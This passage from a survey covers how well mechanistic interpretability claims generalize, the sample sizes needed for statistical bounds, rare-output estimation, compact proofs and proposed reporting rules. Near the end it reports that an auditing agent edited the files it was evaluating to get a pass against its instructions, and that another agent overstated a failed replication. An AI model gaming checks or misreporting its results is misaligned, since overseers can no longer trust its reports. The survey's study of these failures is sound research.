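where the trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. The score is highest when c is the right answer. Across seven families of problems and two kinds of network, they found signs of this algorithm in every network. But there are several suitable sets of matrices, and the choice varied between 50 seeds trained on the five-item problem. They called this evidence for "weak universality", in which networks share general principles, and against "strong universality", in which they share the same features and circuits.

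Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same problem but reached a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They found that almost every neuron distinguishes between sets of permutations, such as those that put item 1 in fifth place and those that don't. Together, the 25 possible combinations of item and place identify the answer. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number.

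Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed that the weights of a single neuron have both the matrix structure described by one side and the set structure described by the other. Neither account fully explained how the neurons work together. In the new explanation, which combines the two, the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors that the network has learned, and pairs of these vectors determine the neurons' weights.

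One study tested two explanations of how networks solve the same problem by using each to prove a minimum accuracy for a network faster than by trying every input. An explanation that leaves out too much gives a guarantee of 0%. Across 100 networks, the older, set-based explanation always gave 0%. The new one gave nearly 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the rest. Many networks in the other half did not match the new explanation, even though they had been trained on the same problem. So a mechanism found in one network can be absent from another trained with a different seed, even when both are equally accurate.

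Neither more data nor more seeds would have resolved this dispute, because the researchers already had every input and both earlier groups had found their patterns in many networks. The interventions that Stander and colleagues used to support their account also gave similar results on a network where Wu, Jaburi and colleagues knew the account couldn't be true. The two groups used the same experimental set-up and drew different conclusions from overlapping evidence, although Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, blame inconsistent methods for the conflict. A useful replication therefore needs a test for which the rival explanations predict different results.

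*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reports that modular addition circuits that an earlier study had considered completely different share a common geometry. Whether two models have the same mechanism can therefore depend on how abstractly researchers describe it.

### Which change does a claim have to survive?

A new seed, a new size, a new family and a fine-tuned successor test different things.

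| Change | Question it answers | Example of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New seed | Does the same training reliably produce this mechanism? | Timing was consistent in Pythia, but position varied |
| New size | Can a small model stand in for a larger one? | The main IOI steps recurred in Pythia up to 2.8 billion parameters |
| New family | Is this true of language models more generally? | Llama 3.1 8B had much weaker head specialization |
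| Fine-tuned successor | Does the finding still hold after an update? | Fine-tuning often strengthens existing mechanisms |

The evidence in the last row comes from Prakash and colleagues (2024), as summarized by Shao and colleagues. It is encouraging, but a monitor could fail even if fine-tuning preserves the mechanism, for example if stronger activations push harmless inputs over a fixed threshold. Tigges and colleagues didn't study fine-tuning, and Dotsinski and colleagues are wary of applying their results to fine-tuned models.

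A claim about a deployed model needs to be tested on the exact version in use, with the inputs its users will provide, and again after each update. Results from other training seeds and model families then add little, because the claim doesn't cover those models. A developer needs those results to reuse a finding without repeating the work. Retraining the same model from scratch requires evidence from several seeds, and applying a circuit found in Pythia to Llama requires evidence from several families.

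### Do small models tell us about frontier models?

Small models are worth studying partly because some mechanisms recur in models of very different sizes. Trott argues that induction heads are good candidates for this because finding repetitions directly helps predict the next token, so any language model would benefit from them. Lieberum and colleagues (2023) studied the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and Venkatesh reports that standard circuit methods worked on it, although the researchers only partly understood what the components did. Small models also take so little compute that researchers can train them many times, which is the only practical way to find out how much a mechanism varies between seeds.

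The main argument against relying on small models is that comparisons across sizes have to use tasks that small models can do. Tigges and colleagues chose simple tasks for this reason, and they warn that harder ones could allow a wider range of algorithms. We can therefore infer little about how large models write software or recognize that someone is testing them from evidence that large and small models identify indirect objects in the same way. The abilities that matter most for safety may have no counterpart in GPT-2 small.

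Direct evidence from the largest models is scarce. The 2026 survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* describes some circuits as universal and many as specific to a model or task. It also concludes that circuit analysis doesn't scale to models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Researchers can already use probes and activation-to-text tools on frontier models, but these don't provide a full circuit to compare with a small model's.

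Chughtai and colleagues argued that if mechanisms are universal, insights from small models will transfer to the models people use. Otherwise, researchers should concentrate on automated methods that can study those models directly. Results since then support a mix of the two. Small models are good for developing methods and finding mechanisms to look for in larger ones, but each mechanism has to be confirmed in the larger model. Finding induction heads in GPT-2, for example, is a good reason to look for them in a frontier model. Small models are much less useful for showing that a larger model lacks a mechanism. Failing to find a mechanism for deception in GPT-2 is no reason to think that a frontier model doesn't have one.

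## How many prompts are needed for a given level of assurance?

Once researchers have decided which model and inputs a claim covers, they can calculate how many prompts to test from the failure rate they will tolerate and the confidence they want. The tolerable failure rate depends on what the claim is for.

### When every prompt passes

Suppose researchers run a circuit on 200 random prompts and it gives the same answer as the full model every time. If the true failure rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of 200 passes in a row is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. At a failure rate of 1%, that is 13%, so a clean result wouldn't be surprising. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

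(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If 200 prompts produce no failures, the failure rate could still be 1.5%, or 15,000 failures in a million prompts.

Drug safety researchers call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how regulators rely on it when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, the rule suits samples above 30, and readers of a zero count should also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. Thoroughness matters for circuits too, because a test that compares only the logits of two names can't detect a case where the circuit's top choice is "them".

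If some prompts fail, the 3 in 3 ÷ n rises to 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two and 10.5 for five. One failure in 200 prompts thus gives an upper bound of 2.4%. For a test with no failures, raising the confidence to 99% changes the bound to 4.6 ÷ n, so reaching the same bound takes about 1.5 times as many prompts. Lowering the upper bound by a factor of ten takes ten times as many prompts.

The rule also assumes that researchers test one circuit, on prompts they didn't use to find it. Suppose they test 20 circuits, each on its own 200 prompts, and every circuit has a true failure rate of 1.5%. Each circuit has about a 5% chance of showing no failures, so there is a 63% chance that at least one will show none. To correct for this, they can divide the 5% by 20, which changes the rule to 6 ÷ n and doubles the number of prompts needed for each circuit.

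### When errors come in degrees

The rule of three works only for yes-or-no tests, but many circuit scores are continuous, such as the divergence between the circuit's probabilities and the model's. For these scores, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso proved a theorem that gives the number of prompts researchers need to set an upper limit, with a chosen confidence, on the circuit's error for 99% of the population.

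The procedure is to test n prompts, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and use the error at position (percentile + margin) × n, rounded up, as the bound. With 1,049 prompts, the 99th percentile and a margin of 0.005, the position is 0.995 × 1,049 ≈ 1,043.8, so the bound is the 1,044th smallest error, which is the sixth largest. This bound is too low only if five or fewer of the sampled prompts come from the worst 1% of the population. The average number is about 10.5, and the binomial probability of five or fewer is just under 5%.

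The first four columns below come from uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, and the last follows from their formula.

| Percentile | Margin | Confidence | Prompts | Error that serves as the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 0.04 | 95% | 59 | Largest |
| 95th | 0.01 | 95% | 1,282 | 52nd largest |
| 99th | 0.005 | 95% | 1,049 | 6th largest |
| 99th | 0.005 | 99% | 1,736 | 9th largest |
| 99.9th | 0.0005 | 99.9% | 31,236 | 16th largest |

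The first row is the rule of three in another form, since 3 ÷ 59 is about 5%. By the same logic, the largest error among 299 prompts is an upper bound on the 99th percentile. This bound can be loose, because the largest error may be far above that percentile. On matched IOI pairs, for example, the 99th percentile was 2.49 and the worst error was 8.83. Testing 1,049 prompts gives a tighter bound.

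It pays to use the exact binomial formula. Hoeffding's inequality, a common textbook shortcut, would require 59,915 prompts in place of 1,049.

In their main test, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso had a million pairs of prompts but only 1,000 independent ones. They calculate that this gives 93% confidence for the 99th percentile with the same margin. Even a perfect bound on the 99th percentile does not show how bad the worst 1% of cases are, and those may be the ones that matter for safety.

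### Rare errors set the size of the test

Some claims concern only a small share of the inputs. For example, GPT-2 small ranks the wrong name above the right one on only 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. A test of 200 prompts would contain fewer than two of these errors on average and would have a 17% chance of containing none. Such a test can show whether a circuit reproduces the model's right answers, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the circuit reproduces the model's mistakes.

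To estimate a share to within a margin of w at 95% confidence, researchers need up to

0.96 ÷ w² relevant cases.

Estimating the share of a model's errors that a circuit reproduces takes 96 errors for a margin of ten percentage points, or about 10,900 random IOI prompts. A margin of five points takes 384 errors, or about 43,000 prompts. Zhang and colleagues left two benchmark tasks out of their study of model errors because one test set contained only seven errors and the other only five. If a circuit had reproduced three of the seven, the true share could have been anywhere from 10% to 82%.

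To run the circuits on fewer IOI prompts, they used stratified sampling, which means sampling separately from different groups. They ran GPT-2 on all 100,000 prompts to find its errors, then ran the circuits only on the 884 errors and a random 10,000 of the 99,116 right answers. To estimate overall agreement, each sampled right answer counts 9.9 times, because the sample includes only about a tenth of them. For the original IOI circuit, the weighted figure is 98.8%. Without the weights it would be 92.7%, because errors make up 8% of the sample but only 0.9% of all prompts.

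Stratified sampling gives each group its own estimate, with the same guarantee as a random sample of that group. It works only if it is easy to tell which group a prompt belongs to. Running GPT-2 once per prompt takes little compute, but nobody has a comparably easy way to identify, say, the conversations in which a model is deceiving someone.

### Prompts that share a template

All the calculations so far assume independent prompts. Prompts from one template aren't independent, since a circuit that fails on one of them may well fail on the others. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household, and they correct for it with an effective sample size:

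effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r).

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the number per template, and r is the correlation between the scores of two prompts from the same template. If r is 0, the template makes no difference. If r is 1, every prompt from a template gets the same score, so the effective sample size is the number of templates.

Take 1,000 prompts from 15 templates, or about 67 per template, and suppose that r is 0.3. That value is only for illustration. The effective sample size is

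1,000 ÷ (1 + 65.7 × 0.3) ≈ 48.

If all 1,000 prompts pass, the upper bound on the failure rate is then roughly 3 ÷ 48 ≈ 6%, compared with 0.3% for independent prompts. (It is a rough figure, because the formula was made for averages and not for counts of zero.)

| Prompts | Templates | Effective sample size at r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 | 48 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 93 |
| 1,000 | 150 | 370 |
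| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Using ten times as many prompts from the same templates barely increases the effective sample size, because it can never exceed the number of templates divided by r, which is 50 here. Doubling the number of templates nearly doubles the effective sample size.

The result depends heavily on r. If r were 0.05, the original 1,000 prompts would count as only 233 independent ones. Researchers can estimate r from a pilot study as the share of the variation in scores that lies between templates. If every prompt passes, pass/fail scores don't vary, so they need a graded score such as divergence. The IOI circuit's ten worst matched pairs all came from one template, which suggests that its r is substantial.

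A cautious researcher can assume that r is 1 and count templates rather than prompts. Even if the circuit shows no failures on fifteen templates, it could still fail on up to 18% of wordings. Prompts can also share other features, such as objects. The IOI data that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used has eight objects, and if failures depend on the object, finding none with those eight still allows failures on up to 31% of objects.

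### Which population does the bound cover?

Each of these bounds applies only to the population the researchers sampled from, so a bound on IOI prompts covers only the prompts that the IOI generator produces. Even a bound based on the number of templates holds only if the 15 are a random sample of all the ways to word the task, and researchers usually write the templates themselves.

Suppose a test on 1,000 independent prompts shows a failure rate of at most 0.3%, but 10% of what users type is unlike anything in the test. In the worst case, every one of those inputs fails. The overall bound is then

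0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 10.3%.

Another million test prompts would reduce only the first term. The second shrinks only if researchers sample from the missing 10%, so a sample of real traffic is more useful than a larger sample from a generator. But traffic changes over time, and people who want a model to misbehave will look for the rare inputs that make it do so.

### Searching for failures

Researchers can also search for failures deliberately instead of sampling at random, which may refute a general claim with far fewer prompts. For example, the search for the worst set of heads to remove from the IOI circuit exposed a large gap that random sets had missed.

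Researchers can't estimate a failure rate from failures found by a search, because the search favours failures, but they can use those failures to decide where to sample. If the failures occur on prompts with a certain kind of object, researchers can draw a few hundred random prompts of that kind and measure the failure rate among them. Multiplying that rate by the share of all prompts that are of that kind estimates how much they add to the overall failure rate.

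A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret and gives no bound, because the result depends on how good the search was. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that training a model to withstand one search method generally protects it only weakly against others. So an unsuccessful search is better evidence if the researchers used several methods and showed that each could find a failure they had planted.

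### Estimating the probability of very rare outputs

To show by random testing that something happens less than once in a billion inputs, researchers would need to run 3 billion inputs without seeing it happen. Wu and Hilton looked for methods that need fewer runs. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and chose output tokens that the models rank first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. For each combination of model and input distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true probabilities. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

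One of their approaches is importance sampling. Suppose a model fails half of the time when a prompt contains a certain word, and one prompt in a million contains it. Researchers can generate prompts in which the word appears half of the time, so that a quarter of all prompts fail. Each failing prompt is now 500,000 times as common as it should be, so the estimate is

0.25 ÷ 500,000 = 0.0000005,

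or one in 2 million, which is correct. The method depends on finding inputs that cause the failure. If the search finds none, the estimate is zero.

The other approach avoids the search by working with activations. It splits each recorded activation into two components and combines every first component with every second one. This turns 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare token. Its weakness is that it assumes the two components are independent.

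Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling and recombining activations both beat random sampling, and that importance sampling did best. Before scoring, however, they adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. They did this partly to deal with estimates of zero. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) scored the methods on the same data without that adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and recombining activations gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest ones.

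Their own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If there are six successive thresholds on the way to the rare output, and a tenth of the activations that reach each one get past it, the output's probability is about one in a million. The method's estimates were less biased overall, but they varied more from token to token, and some were far too low. Which method is better depends on the use; someone auditing for catastrophic failures, for example, may prefer estimates that err on the high side.

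All of these methods produce estimates, not upper bounds, so none of them gives a guarantee. Importance sampling also requires the exact probability of each input. Wu and Hilton could calculate it because they used strings of independently drawn tokens, such as random English words, but nobody can calculate it for what users will type. The methods that work on activations need only a random sample of inputs. All of these methods estimate how often a model produces an output, so to apply them to a mechanistic claim, researchers would have to redefine the rare event as, for example, a disagreement between the circuit and the model.

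There has been some progress on estimates that need no samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. In some cases the method was over 100 times more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, and its advantage grew as events became rarer. So far it works for networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs, a setting very different from a trained language model.

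Related methods help with a different source of uncertainty, the randomness in a model's responses to a single prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a prompt leads to a harmful response, which required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also reports that ordinary rewording could change that probability by orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a modest set of queries to the scale of deployment, provided that past queries resemble future ones.

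### Proofs that cover every input

If the set of possible inputs is small enough, researchers can test every input instead of sampling. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, which is few enough to run a model on all of them and get its exact accuracy, 99.92% on average.

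A compact proof reaches a guarantee with less computation by using an explanation of the model. Here, the explanation is that the model attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. If so, the order of the numbers hardly matters, and a proof needs to check only the sequences that contain at most three different numbers. The proof assumes the worst possible value for anything in the model that the explanation doesn't account for, so it remains valid even if the explanation is incomplete.

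| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Use part of the explanation | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

The guaranteed accuracy falls because worst-case assumptions add up. Gross and colleagues describe small, noise-like irregularities in the weights that do little harm in the real model, but a proof has to allow for all of them lowering accuracy at once. In deeper networks, this could make the guarantee worthless.

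For measuring average accuracy alone, sampling is more efficient than a proof. Testing a few thousand random inputs would be enough to put these models' error rate well below 1% at 95% confidence. The proof adds certainty and a strict test of the explanation, but it doesn't identify the inputs that fail. An accuracy of at least 95.3% still allows up to about 790,000 wrong answers, any one of which would be enough for an attacker.

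Researchers have since written compact proofs by hand for modular addition and for the permutation networks that Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies writing proofs by hand as the main bottleneck for larger models. It proposes deriving the proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE whose features span several layers.

Another line of work proves that a circuit matches its model near chosen inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, connect the model and a copy of the circuit to the same input, then use verification software to check that their outputs never differ by more than a set amount. The guarantee covers every small change to the chosen images, which testing a finite sample could not do. But it applies to small image models, and it isn't obvious what would count as a small change when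 the input is text. Both kinds of proof were still limited to small models as of August 2026, according to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026).

### Certified Circuits

A different kind of guarantee concerns the search for a circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use many random subsets of the prompts to find connections whose place in the circuit doesn't depend on a few particular prompts. The method works in three steps:

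- Make 1,000 random subsets of the prompts, deleting each prompt with a fixed probability, and search for a circuit on each subset.
- Count how often each connection appears in the 1,000 circuits.
- Include a connection if it appears reliably more often than a threshold such as 90%, exclude it if it is absent that often, and otherwise abstain, which leaves it out of the final circuit.

With 99.9% confidence, these decisions would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to R prompts, where

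R = log(1.5 − threshold) ÷ log(deletion probability), rounded down.

With a threshold of 0.9 and a deletion probability of 0.95, R is 9. With 0.95 and 0.99, it is 59.

An R of 59 is impressive for a set of only 100 prompts, but the resulting circuit can miss connections that matter for only some of them. If each prompt has a 99% chance of deletion, a subset contains one prompt on average, and about 37% of subsets should contain none. The result is then close to a vote among circuits for single prompts, which may be very stable even if it leaves out those connections.

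Searching many subsets takes little extra computing time because Anani and colleagues save each input's scores and reuse them. On an image model, 1,000 searches took only 2.4 times as long as one. In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits for IOI, a harder version of IOI and greater-than matched the accuracy of ordinary circuits on familiar kinds of prompt with 38% to 75% fewer connections.

The guarantee doesn't cover whether the circuit is faithful to the model. On harder IOI prompts with added distractions, GPT-2 was right 79% of the time, the ordinary circuit 85%, and the certified circuit 91%. Anani and colleagues count the certified circuit's higher score as an improvement, but a circuit that scores 12 points above the model must disagree with it on at least 12% of the prompts. Certification can therefore answer the objection that a circuit depends on a few particular prompts, but the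 circuit still needs a separate test against the model's behaviour on new ones.

### Sample sizes for different claims

The sample sizes in the table come from the formulas in this section, not from a published standard. They assume 95% confidence and independent inputs drawn at random from the population the claim covers. If several prompts share each template, the required number of prompts grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of prompts per template and r is the correlation between results from the same template. With five prompts per template and an r of 0.3, for example, the requirement rises from 299 prompts to 658, spread over 132 templates.

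| Kind of claim | Example of a target | Independent inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of one output | Why the model gave this answer | 1 prompt |
| Circuit | Disagrees with the model on under 1% of prompts | 299 prompts with no disagreement |
| Circuit, graded error | Upper bound on the 99th percentile, margin 0.005 | 1,049 prompts |
| Circuit, including the model's mistakes | Share of mistakes reproduced, to within 10 points | 96 mistakes (about 10,900 prompts for GPT-2 on IOI) |
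| Feature label | Precision and recall, each to within 10 points | 96 firings and 96 appearances of the concept |
| Probe, false alarms | Under 0.1% of harmless inputs | 2,995 harmless inputs with no false alarm |
| Probe, missed cases | Under 1% of harmful inputs | 299 harmful inputs with none missed |
| Steering vector | Share of inputs it moves the right way, to within 5 points | 384 inputs |
| Mechanism that recurs after retraining | Present for at least 90% of seeds | 29 seeds, all with the mechanism |
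| Absence, as a rate | Behaviour occurs on under one input in a million | 3 million inputs with no occurrence |
| Absence, without exception | Behaviour never occurs | Every possible input, or a proof |

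## What reporting and replication rules have been proposed?

Readers can check a study against these sample sizes only if the study states which inputs it tested and which inputs its claim covers. As of November 2026, mechanistic interpretability had no agreed rules for reporting this information. A survey from that month, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), lists incompatible metrics and carefully selected examples among the field's persistent problems. Several groups have proposed rules, and two of these groups began by auditing existing papers.

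### Wording that outruns the evidence

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of published claims with the evidence for them. They sorted both into the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels, which they also used in their example of a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Level | Question | Typical methods | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correlation | Do the activations vary with the behaviour? | Probes, reading what activates a feature | "predicts", "is decodable from" |
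| 2. Intervention | Does changing the activations change the behaviour on average? | Ablation, activation patching, steering | "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| 3. Counterfactual | On this particular input, would the output have been different? | Tests of necessity or uniqueness | "encodes", "computes", "the circuit" |

The step from level 2 to level 3 is the least obvious. To say what would have happened on a particular prompt, researchers have to specify what else in the model stays fixed. For example, ablating the name movers in the IOI circuit had little effect, but the effect would presumably have been much larger if Wang and colleagues had frozen the backup heads.

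A claim's gap is the number of levels by which its wording exceeds its method. If researchers train a probe and write that the model "encodes" grammatical number, the gap is 2. Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers and found a gap in 53.5% of the 185 they could score. Most gaps were one level, typically a patching result described as "the circuit" for a task. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the gaps.

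| Type of paper | Papers | Average share of claims with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit discovery | 16 | 64% |
| Where models store knowledge | 3 | 50% |
| Other | 19 | 47% |
| Evaluations and benchmarks | 5 | 45% |
| Applied work | 7 | 35% |

Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the overall rate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. They scored "may encode" the same as "encodes", and "the circuit" may mean only "the circuit we found". Without the 12 gaps that depend only on such conventions, the rate falls to 47%. Several other groups have since replicated the results of one paper with overstated wording.

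Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model, extracted the claims and did most of the rating, using definitions that people had written. A check of 43 claims against the original papers led to corrections in 16% of them. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then rated all the claims again from the same codebook, and the share with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%. Opus 4.5's share was 42% this time. The figure of roughly half therefore depends heavily on the rater. With so few papers of each type, the differences between types could also be due to chance.

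The proposed remedy is a seven-point checklist. Researchers would state what they measured, the level of their method, the level of their claim, whether the method's level is at least as high, which alternatives they haven't ruled out, what they varied to test robustness, and what the claim applies to "and not beyond". However, the checklist classifies "X encodes Y" as a correlational claim, while the audit classified it as a counterfactual one. A probing paper could therefore follow the checklist and still get the worst possible score in the audit, so the field would first have to agree on what "encodes" means.

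The entry on scope would help most with generalization. For the IOI study, it might read "GPT-2 small, on prompts from 15 templates with two people, one of whom is named twice". Readers would then have known that the claim didn't cover prompts where both names repeat, though they still wouldn't have known what the circuit does on those prompts.

### Assumptions left unstated

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for a different omission, the failure to state identification assumptions. These are conditions that must hold before a result can support a causal conclusion. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the patch doesn't switch on an inactive parallel circuit. If it does, the change in output may come from that circuit instead of the one under study.

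In an audit of ten papers, Lin and Liu found no section dedicated to such assumptions, though six papers discussed them in part. Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no such section, but this result was almost guaranteed because they saw only each paper's title, abstract and basic details, not the main text. The evidence about full papers therefore comes from the first ten, which Lin and Liu chose deliberately and a single person coded.

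The two coders also disagreed often. They gave the same answer for 57% of papers on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions even in part, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Agreement was somewhat higher, at 0.43, on whether papers treat a good score, such as high faithfulness, as proof of a cause. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers did this, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements. Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement on disclosure supports their case, because clear statements would have been easy to code, but vague coding rules would produce the same disagreement.

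Their proposed rule has five parts:

- The abstract says whether the paper makes a causal claim.
- If it does, the abstract also names the strategy that supports the claim.
- A numbered section lists the assumptions, with reasons and evidence for each.
- For every core assumption, the paper provides a test, an analysis of what happens if it is violated, or a description of what would count against it.
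- The paper discusses how its conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

One proposed rule is that researchers state the assumptions behind an interpretability claim, as econometricians do for causal estimates, so that critics know what to challenge. Early studies of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) assumed, without saying so, that an SAE recovers the model's own features. Leask and colleagues later found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Researchers might have run that test sooner if the early studies had stated their assumption.

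The rule would have added less to the IOI study. Lin and Liu record the study as testing none of its assumptions, but its completeness test checked whether the circuit included everything relevant and exposed a large gap. Their lists also omit the assumption that matters most for generalization, that the tested prompts resemble the inputs the claim covers.

### Repeating the search and predicting in advance

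Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to take at least 100 bootstrap samples of their prompts, search for a circuit using each sample, and report how much the circuits and their error rates vary. They suggest a minimum mean Jaccard index of 0.8 and ask for a caveat on any circuit that falls below it. They also ask researchers to justify their settings and show how the circuit changes when they alter the comparison prompts in different ways.

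This rule would have required a caveat for many circuits, since the average in their own bootstrap experiments was 0.56. But some circuits that fail it are still useful. In the largest Pythia model that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, the copying circuits found using separate samples had an overlap below 0.4 but worked about equally well.

Very large circuits can pass by chance. Suppose two circuits each contain a random 90% of a model's connections. They share 81% of all connections, and 99% are in at least one of them, so their overlap is

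0.81 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.82.

Researchers should report the overlap they would expect from random circuits of the same size. Even a circuit found using a single template can get a perfect score, because the bootstrap adds no new wordings.

In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes a rule that addresses new inputs more directly. Researchers would derive a prediction from their explanation, register it before generating the test data, and test it on models they haven't used. They would then run interventions with proper controls and test the claim on a different kind of data.

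Registering a prediction could have exposed the main flaw in the explanation of indirect object identification (IOI). The proposed algorithm, "discard the repeated name", predicts about 50% accuracy when both names repeat. Wang and colleagues measured about 77% and presented it as a drop in the model's performance. If they had registered the 50% prediction beforehand, the result would also have been evidence against the algorithm.

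### Grades of evidence

Mechanistic Validity, a 2026 website, grades claims about circuits by the evidence for them. It considers whether the claim is well defined, whether the parts cause the behaviour, whether the result holds elsewhere, whether the measurements are reliable, and whether the interpretation fits the evidence. The weakest of the five limits the grade, so excellent causal evidence can't make up for an unreliable measurement. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* defines the grading tiers.

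| Tier | Main requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise, testable claim and at least one measurement | An SAE feature that fires mostly on nouns |
| Causally suggestive | Ablating the parts has more effect than ablating random ones | IOI circuit, as first evaluated |
| Mechanistically supported | The parts are sufficient and specific to the behaviour, and the result replicates | Greater-than circuit |
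| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree | Induction heads, the strongest candidate |
| Validated (within scope) | Every part explained, a new numerical prediction confirmed, and the limits of the claim tested | Modular addition in a toy model |

Two other verdicts are outside the scale. A claim is "disconfirmed" if the evidence contradicts it and "underdetermined" if the evidence fits several explanations. The project calls the docstring circuit underdetermined because the model might be tracking variable names or copying from a fixed position, and nobody has run the experiment that would distinguish the two.

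The tiers separate kinds of causal evidence better than they measure how widely a claim holds. To reach the third tier, a result has to replicate across two of the following: templates, ablation methods and random seeds. Researchers could choose the last two. The fourth tier requires either two new prompt distributions or two model sizes, and researchers could choose model sizes. A claim could therefore reach the second-highest tier without anyone having tested it on a second wording.

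The project borrows from medicine, where generalizing from a sample is a familiar problem. Its models include the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill's 1965 list of considerations for judging whether an association is causal, and GRADE, a system that rates the certainty of clinical evidence from high to very low. GRADE lowers the rating for evidence that is inconsistent, imprecise or indirect, for example when the patients studied differ from those in question. By that standard, prompts from templates are indirect evidence about what users type, and a similar downgrade would fix the weakness in the tiers.

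### Public review and automated audits

Lan and colleagues want guidelines to develop from continuous public review. They propose a website for critiques, negative results and partial replications that wouldn't fill a paper. Researchers would also use it to debate proposed guidelines and revise them as new evidence appeared. Each claim would link to the results it depends on, so people following the claim would get a warning if one of those results failed.

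Such work already exists but is easy to miss. For example, Lan and colleagues mention a researcher who ran a stricter test on the IOI circuit and recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference. The result appeared in a comment on a forum post. A shared record might also have brought together the conflicting accounts of permutation networks sooner, although settling that dispute took new analysis.

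One proposal illustrates an audit with an invented study that claims to have found the parts of a model that recognize heart attacks in short descriptions of patients. The auditors repeat the experiment with new random seeds and equivalent prompts, and the results hold up. But the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors compare the logits of "urgent" and "not urgent" instead, several supposedly important parts have no effect or the opposite effect, so they reject the claim. More prompts of the same kind wouldn't have revealed this problem with the metric. The proposed guidelines also ask for several templates, datasets and seeds, but they don't specify how many.

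Audits like this take a lot of expert time. Bai and colleagues automated part of the work with MechEvalAgent, which they built on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and used in their audit of 30 research projects. It compares a paper's claims with its code, runs the code, attempts a replication, and checks whether the findings extend to a new model or new data. It found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts had identified and 51 that they had missed. Agreement with the experts was above 80%, but averaged about 45% for versions that couldn't run code.

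More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure. Some failures were minor, such as missing packages or needlessly repeated code, so a project with a failure didn't necessarily have wrong findings. Others were serious. In one attempt to replicate the IOI study, an AI agent concluded that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, even though its circuit had retained −4.2% of the model's performance. A reader who saw only the conclusion would have counted this as a successful replication.

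The comparison with human experts has limits because the three experts co-wrote the paper. The tests of generalization were also sometimes shallow. For example, the agent might check only whether early layers played a similar role in another model, which the experts considered insufficient. In early runs, the agent edited the files it was evaluating to justify a pass, despite instructions not to, so Bai and colleagues restricted its file access and monitored changes.

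### Are standards premature?

One objection to setting rules now is that researchers are still inventing methods, so a standard written for today's circuits might discourage better ideas or soon become irrelevant. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines can start as drafts and change with the evidence, and that broad approaches such as patching and steering are likely to last. They also argue against waiting, because the literature will be harder to organize once it is larger and more varied.

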